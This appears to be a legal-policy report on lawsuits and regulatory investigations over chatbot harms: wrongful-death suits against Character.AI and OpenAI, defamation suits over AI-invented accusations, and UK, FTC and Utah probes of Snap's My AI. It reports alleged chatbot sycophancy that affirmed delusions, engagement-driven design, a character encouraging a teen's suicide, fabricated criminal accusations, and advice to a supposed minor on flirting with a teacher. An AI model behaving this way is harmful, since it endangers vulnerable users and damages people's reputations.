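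Strict liability covers products, such as a ladder, but generally not services, such as a haircut. Software doesn't fit neatly into either group. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agreed, families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

California courts find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That helps families, because the company knows far more about the alternatives it rejected. In many other states, the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible.

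The plaintiffs in the eight OpenAI cases object to five features of ChatGPT:

- a memory that stores intimate details about the user
- humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy
- sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- persistent efforts to keep the conversation going
- constant availability, which lets the chatbot take the place of other people

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI argue that features such as the chatbot's empathetic tone and flattery fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI would probably find an empathetic tone easier to defend than flattery that reinforces a delusion. The tone may comfort far more users than it harms, which a court would count as a benefit, while such flattery has no obvious benefit.

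A well-designed product can still be defective if the company doesn't warn people about dangers it knows or should know about. Few parents would guess that a homework assistant could become their child's closest confidant, so a warning might be valuable. But the plaintiff has to show that it would have made a difference. Megan Garcia, who sued the maker of Character.AI over her son's death, says she would have stopped him from using the app. Eric Goldman, a law professor who is skeptical of most of these claims, asks in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* whether she would ever have seen a warning inside an app that only her son used.

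The plaintiff usually must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury. Judges have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, for which the defendant is not responsible. Many make an exception if the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the death. This may help explain why the families suing OpenAI allege "AI-related delusional disorder" as well as suicidal thoughts.

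Plaintiffs can sometimes establish negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. Four of the families suing OpenAI rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" could be a problem for them, since they would presumably have to show that people at the company acted with intent, and the chatbot's words alone might not be enough.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

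In October 2024, Garcia filed the first U.S. wrongful death suit against an AI company over a chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized her allegations when it ruled on whether the case could go ahead.

Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations became romantic or sexual. He grew withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media.

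In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her right then. The character encouraged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, but in 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that year to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with computing power in 2023. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

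The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim and that Character.AI was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and the founders said a Florida court had no power over them.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's case proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway was deciding whether Garcia could try to prove her case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the one most directly about psychological harm, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. The founders could renew their objection after 90 days, during which Garcia could gather evidence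 about their control of the company.

### The product ruling

Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems, but not to the extent that they concern ideas or expressions in the app. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes the ruling as one of the first on whether a chatbot is a product.

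Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app does. The criticism seems too broad for age checks, since a jury would not need to read a 14-year-old's conversations to decide whether the company should have kept him out. The criticism is much stronger for sycophancy, where the alleged defect is a tendency to choose certain words. Several features in the OpenAI cases fall between those two, so Conway's distinction may help those plaintiffs less than it helped Garcia.

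Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google on two theories. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing power. If she proved this, Google could be liable like the maker of a faulty car part. Conway also thought that internal warnings from Google's researchers could support a claim that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

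Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app. Goldman points out that Google had not yet been able to present evidence of any fixes made after the 2021 warnings. He also worries that model developers would stop letting other companies build on their models if they could be liable for whatever those companies made. That could happen, although Conway relied on Google's unusually close involvement, not just its supply of a model.

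### The speech ruling

The defendants compared the case with lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," their lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News. They relied more on users' right to receive the chatbot's words than on any right of the company to speak.

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could raise its users' rights, citing a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" this "at this stage". The defendants had likened the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection, but in her view they had not explained how they were alike. The Supreme Court protected video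 games because they communicate ideas through features such as dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not said why words that a language model strings together also communicate ideas.

Garcia argued that the outputs are "probabilistic computations", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Free-speech advocates thought the question was easy and that Conway got it wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) makes a similar criticism. Goldman argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for Conway was who was speaking.

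The critics are probably right that people read a chatbot's words for their meaning. But calling the output speech would not have ended the case. US law allows liability for some harmful speech, including fraud, and Garcia argued that age checks and filters for obscene material could be required without restricting any protected expression. Other judges may give companies more protection than Conway did. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling that relied partly on the First Amendment to reject claims about Roblox, an allegedly addictive game platform.

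Conway left the question open, and the case ended before she returned to it. Character Technologies settled with Garcia and several other families in 2026 for an undisclosed amount, as Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. Google settled too. No jury heard the evidence, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The injury suits against OpenAI mostly concern people who came to rely on ChatGPT, a general assistant, as a companion. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

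The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines also say OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would be useful evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI could hardly call automatic blocking impractical while using it to protect copyright.

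OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

Both points are relevant but not decisive. An existing illness doesn't excuse a company that made it worse, and a vulnerable user may be exactly the person a safeguard should protect. The 100 referrals could help the Raines, because a system that detected the danger so often might reasonably have done more than repeat its advice. A jury would need to read the whole chat log to judge what the chatbot wrote between those referrals.

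### The coordinated cases

On November 6, 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern deaths. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin say that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. All seven suits, like the Raines', concern GPT-4o, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses one of the seven, in which the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and death.

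Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, and then took his own life. Her estate sued in December 2025. Fortune (2025) describes the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft as a defendant. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT even though it knew OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

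On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 12 cases, including those brought by the Raines and the Adams estate. Under this procedure, one judge manages related cases from different California courts, so lawyers don't have to question the same witnesses again for each case and different judges don't issue conflicting rulings. Each case can still have its own trial.

OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and the bank representing the Adams estate opposed it. The Raines had sued about ten weeks before most of the others and had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to manage them. Until then, the two sides had to keep discussing unresolved evidence requests but could not ask a judge to settle disputes about them.

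As of early December 2026, no chatbot injury case against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict or a ruling on liability, and no trial date for the coordinated cases appears to be public.

### Later suits against OpenAI

Soelberg's own estate also sued OpenAI, in federal court. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss it in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in both courts over the same two deaths.

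New suits kept arriving through 2026, and their subjects became more varied:

- In June a mother blamed ChatGPT's design for her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports.
- In July a man with bipolar disorder said the chatbot had drawn him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He survived.
- On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
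- Also in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over advice on reducing her medication. They say ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has an additional defense when someone other than the user is hurt. A widow is suing in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, so another judge may soon have to consider the question that Conway left open.

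### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, a person lied about on a forum can sue whoever wrote the lie but usually not the forum. The protection does not cover material that the service helped to create, because the law treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating information as one of its providers.

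A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines what other people have written and that each reply depends on the user's prompt. Character Technologies could add that users write the names and descriptions of many of its characters. But the model composes sentences that no user wrote, and Garcia alleged that even custom characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The words "in part" make the company's position difficult, because a company can be partly responsible for content that a user helped create. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law might not protect AI-generated text, but the Court has not decided the question.

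Families may have a way around Section 230 even if a court applies it to chatbots. Plaintiffs suing social media companies have argued that the design of the platform hurt them, not any particular post. A California judge refused in November 2025 to throw out such claims and sent three cases to test trials, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. In February 2026 another California judge tentatively took the same view of the state's suit against TikTok. Chatbot companies seem to have a weaker defense than those platforms because they supply the words as well as the design.

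The *Garcia* ruling does not settle the matter, because the defendants' arguments that Conway described did not include Section 230. The omission may have been tactical. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defense but undermines any claim that somebody else provided them. Goldman suggests that relying on the users' right to receive the words let the defendants avoid saying whether they were the publisher.

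### How well lawsuits investigate

Settlements are the biggest weakness of lawsuits as investigations. Garcia had won the right to pursue discovery, but because she settled, no judge or jury had to decide what Character Technologies and Google knew or whether the app contributed to her son's death. A family has good reasons to settle, such as needing the money and wanting to avoid years of reliving the death. But the public has no say in that decision and may lose the only full account of what happened.

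Supporters reply that lawsuits inform the public long before a verdict. Garcia's complaint drew attention to Google's decision in 2021 and to characters that posed as therapists, and it prompted several states to investigate. Garcia (2025) also attached filings from her case to her testimony before a Senate committee. These benefits are real, but most came from a complaint written before the defendants had handed over their files. A complaint gives only one side's version, and the case settled before those claims could be tested at trial.

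Lawyers also favor cases involving the most severe injuries. Preparing a case with dozens of witnesses is expensive, and lawyers who are paid out of the damages need cases that could bring in enough to cover the expense. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination involved a death, and the other three involved severe delusions. Someone who has only become lonelier and sleeps badly is unlikely to find a lawyer. Coordination may lower the cost for these people, since they can share the same evidence about the product. The lawyers behind the request said they were looking into dozens of similar claims. California's companion-chatbot law may also help some people with less severe injuries.

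A defendant may also run out of money. When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Anyone who discovers an injury now will have to compete with the company's other creditors. The ruling on Google was so important to families because, if a wealthy supplier can share liability, they may still be compensated when a small app company fails.

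How fast a case moves depends heavily on what the plaintiff asks for. Families seeking damages for a death usually wait years, but a court can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to protect her from an ex-boyfriend whom she accused of using ChatGPT to stalk her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account blocked and gave OpenAI until April 17, eight days after she sued, to hand over his chat logs.

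Rulings can also differ from state to state. Rinkerman (2026) describes the concern that piecemeal liability could hold back American AI development. The cost to developers is hard to estimate because no chatbot case has produced a verdict. However, juries have already considered psychological harm from software. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

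Companies have changed their chatbots without waiting for such a verdict. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Character Technologies moved to ban teenagers from open-ended chats in 2025, while it was fighting Garcia's suit and under investigation by several states. The timing suggests that the threat of damages had some effect, though regulators and bad publicity also put pressure on the companies. Besides money, the Adams estate wants a court to order OpenAI to install safeguards, which would be more lasting than a voluntary change.

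## Defamation lawsuits over false statements by AI

Defamation is a false statement that injures someone's reputation. Courts have dealt with such injuries for centuries and know them better than any other intangible harm. A judge can read the statement and check it against the facts, which is usually simpler than deciding how months of conversation affected a teenager's mind. Defamation law also protects people who never used the product, whom consumer agencies mostly can't help, and businesses, which can't complain about inaccurate personal data under the GDPR.

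### The four elements

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused damage. All four are harder to prove when a language model produced the statement.

A statement of fact is one that a reasonable reader would take as a claim about the real world, and not as a joke, an opinion or a guess. AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, and argue that the warnings change how people read those answers. Google offers its AI Overviews to people searching for facts, but in January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026).

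Publication means that at least one person other than the plaintiff received the statement. If only the plaintiff saw a chatbot's reply, there was no publication. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so the company's logs may be the only record of who got which answer.

The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

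Many states presume harm when a false statement accuses someone of a serious crime, while others require evidence of harm. Either way, a plaintiff is unlikely to recover much money if the accusation reached only one reader, who doubted it. A company may also invoke Section 230, but that defense looks weak for text its own model generated.

### Whether a company knows what its model writes

A language model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so the plaintiff has to look at the state of mind of the people who built and run it. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) writes in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a plaintiff must ultimately show actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole. That is difficult when no employee sees an answer before the user does. Employees at AI companies know that models sometimes invent things, but this doesn't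 mean they know that a particular accusation is false.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about free speech, argues that once someone tells a company that its model is making a specific false accusation, people at the company know about it and are at fault if they let it continue. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he applied this argument to the activist Robby Starbuck's allegation that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers learned of them. Volokh thought this might be enough to establish actual malice if Starbuck could prove it.

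The argument is stronger when a model repeats the same error than when it invents a new one each time, because telling a company about a false murder conviction does not alert it to a false fraud charge. The plaintiff could reply that after several complaints the company knows its model is unreliable about this person and should stop it from answering questions about them. US courts have not settled how far that duty goes.

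### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT could not open the link he provided and invented a complaint instead, according to RBR's *AI Hallucination Not Defamation*. In that complaint, the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the real case.

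Riehl was much less likely than most people to be fooled. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT's data ended before the lawsuit was filed. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended the company, lists four grounds:

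1. The output had no defamatory meaning. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts.
2. OpenAI was not negligent. It had warned users and worked to reduce errors, and Walters had not shown that a reasonable developer would have done more.
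3. OpenAI did not act with actual malice. Walters argued that the company knew ChatGPT could invent things and marketed it as a research tool anyway. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.
4. Walters had suffered no damages. Riehl did not believe the accusation, and Walters could not point to any loss.

The findings on meaning and damages depended heavily on Riehl, so they would help a company much less if its chatbot gave the same answer to an employer who believed it. The negligence finding could matter more, because it would protect almost any developer that warns its users and keeps trying to improve accuracy.

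Clay Calvert, a specialist in media law, defends Cason's ruling in an essay for AEI (2025). He thinks that it gives companies a reason to warn users and invest in reducing errors, and that a newspaper that reprinted the accusation would be easier to sue. Both points are fair, but the second helps people only when a publication repeats the false accusation against them. It doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer quietly turns down because of what a chatbot said. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in other states.

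### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed a run of canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company alleges that AI Overviews cited many sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

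Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It gives the example of a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract that month because of what Google had displayed, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River seems to have evidence of economic loss and does not appear to be a public figure, so it would probably have to prove only negligence.

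The size of the loss is less certain. In March 2025 Wolf River put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google will presumably argue that Wolf River also lost sales for other reasons. But a canceled contract with a stated reason is still much better evidence than most victims of intangible harm could produce.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, where large companies generally prefer to defend themselves. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had moved it too late. Google had 30 days to do so after Wolf River demanded $24.7 million, but it waited almost three months. As of early December 2026, no verdict or ruling on liability appears to be public.

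### Robby Starbuck's cases against Meta and Google

Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He had found out in August 2024, when a motorcycle dealership he had angered posted a screenshot. He argued in his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), that such falsehoods can reach even people who have never used the AI. The parties settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

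Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17. They included accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Google did not claim that any of the accusations were true. It said that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to get these answers and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

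Starbuck's case depends on Google having had notice. He first complained publicly to Google about its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023. An employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements was made.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Under Delaware's rules, she had to let it continue if Starbuck could conceivably win. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them. But she had not seen the letters, and the notice argument would be much weaker if they described different accusations.

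Adams also explained why *Walters* did not help Google. Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about the warnings and about Riehl, while Adams did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the statement. Starbuck's fear of attack, which he says worsened after the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk, was enough to support his claim for damages at this stage. Defamation law can therefore compensate for distress if a false statement caused it.

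Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately engineered to damage people like him. Adams accepted both as possible, and this part of the ruling is harder to defend. Volokh calls a chatbot's supposed admissions red herrings, and he is surely right. A model doesn't normally have access to its maker's usage records or motives, and it can make up a user count as well as a criminal record. Google's logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery. No trial result has been reported. Google assumed for the dismissal ruling that AI output can be defamatory, so it can still contest that later.

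James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois may be a clearer test of notice, meaning whether the company had been told about the error. A federal judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Keene's amended complaint, Google's AI stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence and made a very similar claim in June 2026, after he says he had told Google it was wrong. If he proves that, Google can't easily argue that each statement was a new error.

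### German orders against xAI and Google

German courts have moved faster. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to an X user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a German campaign group, with the claim that a high share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money.

Seven weeks later, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It issued the preliminary injunction without a hearing because the post was still online. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true. It made no difference to the judges that software had written the post. They reasoned that users would be especially likely to believe Grok's answers because Grok describes them as fact-based, and that xAI had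 adopted the words as its own by presenting them on its account.

In May 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), considered a case about a Munich publisher. When people searched for the publisher, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam, and an AI Overview then stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. Google argued in its defense that its overviews display other people's information.

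The Munich judges rejected that defense. The overview had its own wording and structure, opened by answering "yes", and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different company (UTS, 2026). The judges also refused to excuse Google on the grounds that users could check the links. People can generally sue over a false headline even if the article corrects it, and a summary that readers had to verify line by line would not be very useful.

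They were also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody might be answerable for the rest, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations. In June, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* that the company had said it would appeal.

### Why an order to stop is easier to win in Germany

A German plaintiff who wants a false statement stopped does not have to prove fault. The court asks whether the statement unlawfully injures the plaintiff's rights and whether the defendant is responsible for it, not what an engineer knew. Walters, who failed to prove either negligence or actual malice, would not have faced that requirement.

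German law also helps plaintiffs by requiring the defendant to prove that a factual claim is true if it seriously damages a reputation. In Munich, Google pointed to angry customer reviews, but the judges held that anonymous complaints did not establish the facts. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the dubious companies. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the claim is false, at least on matters of public concern.

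German plaintiffs can get an injunction without proving lost sales, but there must be a risk that the statement will be repeated. Google could not remove that risk by pointing out that its overview had changed, because it had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty for any repetition and its algorithms might produce the same text again. That reasoning suits language models well, since they can repeat an answer after it has stopped appearing.

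US judges are much more reluctant than German judges to order anyone to stop speaking, especially before a trial has established that the statement is false, because the First Amendment strongly disfavors such orders. American plaintiffs therefore mostly sue for damages, which requires proving fault and usually some evidence of harm. Part of this difference comes from the remedy sought, because German plaintiffs who want damages generally have to prove fault too.

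Neither German order compensated the plaintiffs for the injury, and the Munich judges refused to ban two of the statements. One was that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. This statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

### What the suits reveal about the errors

These cases have established fairly well what the models wrote, but much less about why they wrote it. In two of them, the cause could be found without looking inside the model. In *Walters*, the conversation showed that ChatGPT could not open a link and produced a plausible complaint anyway. In the Munich case, the judges compared the overview with its sources and found that it had mixed up companies.

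In Keene's case, Google's AI may have made a similar mistake by confusing him with a prisoner who really was serving a life sentence. The television series *Black Bird* dramatizes Keene's undercover work beside that prisoner. This explanation remains a guess until Google produces its records.

A defamation case can also end without anyone finding out what caused the false statement. The plaintiff has to prove that the statement was false and that the company was at fault, but doesn't have to show which training data or design choice produced it. Meta's settlement ended one chance to find the cause. German preliminary proceedings are quick partly because they involve no American-style discovery, so a court can stop a false claim without learning why the AI made it. Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River could learn more if their cases get far enough, since a plaintiff who has to prove negligence has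 good reason to ask how Google tested its summaries and handled complaints.

### Who is left out

The plaintiffs have included a radio host, a well-known activist, a television producer, a solar company and a campaign group, so they are not typical victims. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, which is very few for products with so many users.

Money is one reason people with small claims may not sue. Walters litigated for almost two years and recovered nothing. American plaintiffs generally pay their own lawyers even if they win, and few lawyers would take the case of someone humiliated in front of one neighbor. Small claims are somewhat easier to bring in Germany. The Hamburg court valued Campact's case at only €10,000, which helps keep fees down, and ordered xAI to pay the costs. But plaintiffs there still have to find a lawyer and risk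 paying the other side's costs if they lose.

Other victims never find out about the false statement. Wolf River learned of the error because customers mentioned it, and Starbuck because an opponent posted a screenshot. A landlord or employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant may not tell the applicant what it said, and the company that runs the chatbot generally has no duty to do so. Volokh's notice argument can't help people who don't know there is anything to report. Many US states also allow only a year or two to sue, often counted from publication, so a person who discovers the accusation later may be too late to sue.

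Defamation law also leaves out most civic harm. If a chatbot gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline, the error isn't defamatory because it doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

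## Who can obtain the evidence and understand it

Most investigations of intangible harm, like the defamation suits against Google, depend on company records. Investigators who can't get the records have to work from screenshots, and those who can't interpret them have to trust the company's explanation. People who favor regulators, courts or a new investigating body disagree partly about which of these institutions can both obtain the records and interpret them.

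### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who can compel it | How quickly | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Courts, data protection authorities, the FTC, state attorneys general | About a week for one account in an emergency, well over a year for a large sample | Excerpts in court filings, often redacted |
| Model version and the company's instructions to it | Courts, the FTC, attorneys general, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | Unclear, because few public cases have turned on it | Very little |
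| Safety tests and risk assessments | Data protection and online safety regulators, the FTC, attorneys general, courts | Weeks, if the regulator knows which document to request | Usually a regulator's summary |
| Internal messages | Mostly courts, the FTC and attorneys general | Months or years, because companies often contest the scope | Quotations chosen by the plaintiff |
| Usage data | The FTC, eSafety, attorneys general, courts | 45 days on paper in the FTC's chatbot study, much longer in practice | Mostly totals |

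A chat log shows what the chatbot wrote to one person. To find out why it wrote that, an investigator also needs the model version and instructions in use at the time. Internal messages can show what staff knew about the problem, and usage data or a large sample of logs can show how common it was.

How quickly an institution can get these records depends heavily on how hard the company resists, and also on which institution is asking. Election regulators and ombudsmen mostly can't demand any of them from a chatbot company, and a British coroner may need Ofcom's help to get them.

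### Snap's My AI: the UK investigation

My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. It runs on OpenAI's technology, and Snap markets it as a friend. Snap released it to paying subscribers on February 27, 2023, and to all UK users on April 19. Three institutions have since investigated it, so it is the best available case for comparing how they work.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, met Snap the day after My AI's full UK launch. It then asked informally for the company's assessment of the product's privacy risks. Snap declined, calling the assessment a "live document", according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). On May 19 the ICO served a formal notice. Snap sent the latest version within a week and three earlier ones, partly redacted, a few days later. The ICO insisted on unredacted copies and had all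 four versions by June 5, 17 days after the notice.

In every version, Snap had rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even after its safeguards. UK law requires a company that reaches that conclusion to consult the regulator before it starts processing data, and Snap had not done so. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law. It proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment.

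Snap delivered a much more detailed fifth version the next month. It also said that "high" was a mistake for "medium" and had been copied from one version to the next without anyone noticing. The ICO saw some inconsistency in this account but accepted it, partly because a senior executive had signed a witness statement. It closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an enforcement notice.

By then Snap had also changed its privacy policy, its parental tools and the notice people see when they first use My AI. But the ICO judged only whether the risk assessment was adequate as of November 22, 2023, almost nine months after the first launch. It made no finding about My AI's wider compliance with privacy law, and the case did not settle whether the chatbot gave teenagers dangerous advice. The public version of the decision omits how many teenagers used My AI.

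### Snap's My AI: the FTC and Utah

FTC staff were checking Snap's compliance with a privacy order in force since 2014 when they began looking at other possible violations, including some involving My AI. On January 16, 2025, the agency announced that it had reason to believe Snap was breaking the law or about to, and that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department. The three-paragraph *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) mentions alleged harm to young users but gives no evidence.

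The FTC usually discloses even less about a referral. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson, who became chairman days later, called the meeting that approved the matter "farcical" and said he had not taken part.

The Justice Department did not act before its legal deadline, so the complaint went back to the FTC. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* adds that the FTC had taken no further action and given no sign that it would. In May 2026 the FTC's page for the case still listed only the two statements from January 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency had strong evidence and didn't pursue it, or never had much. Snap is also part of the FTC's chatbot study, so the agency may know more by now.

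Utah's investigators combined a subpoena with their own tests. Snap sent them records in February and March 2024, and they opened Snapchat accounts in the names of invented children. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) described the results in the complaint that the state filed on June 30, 2025:

- My AI kept chatting with a user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, although Snapchat's minimum age is 13.
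- It advised a supposed 15-year-old on how to flirt with her teacher.
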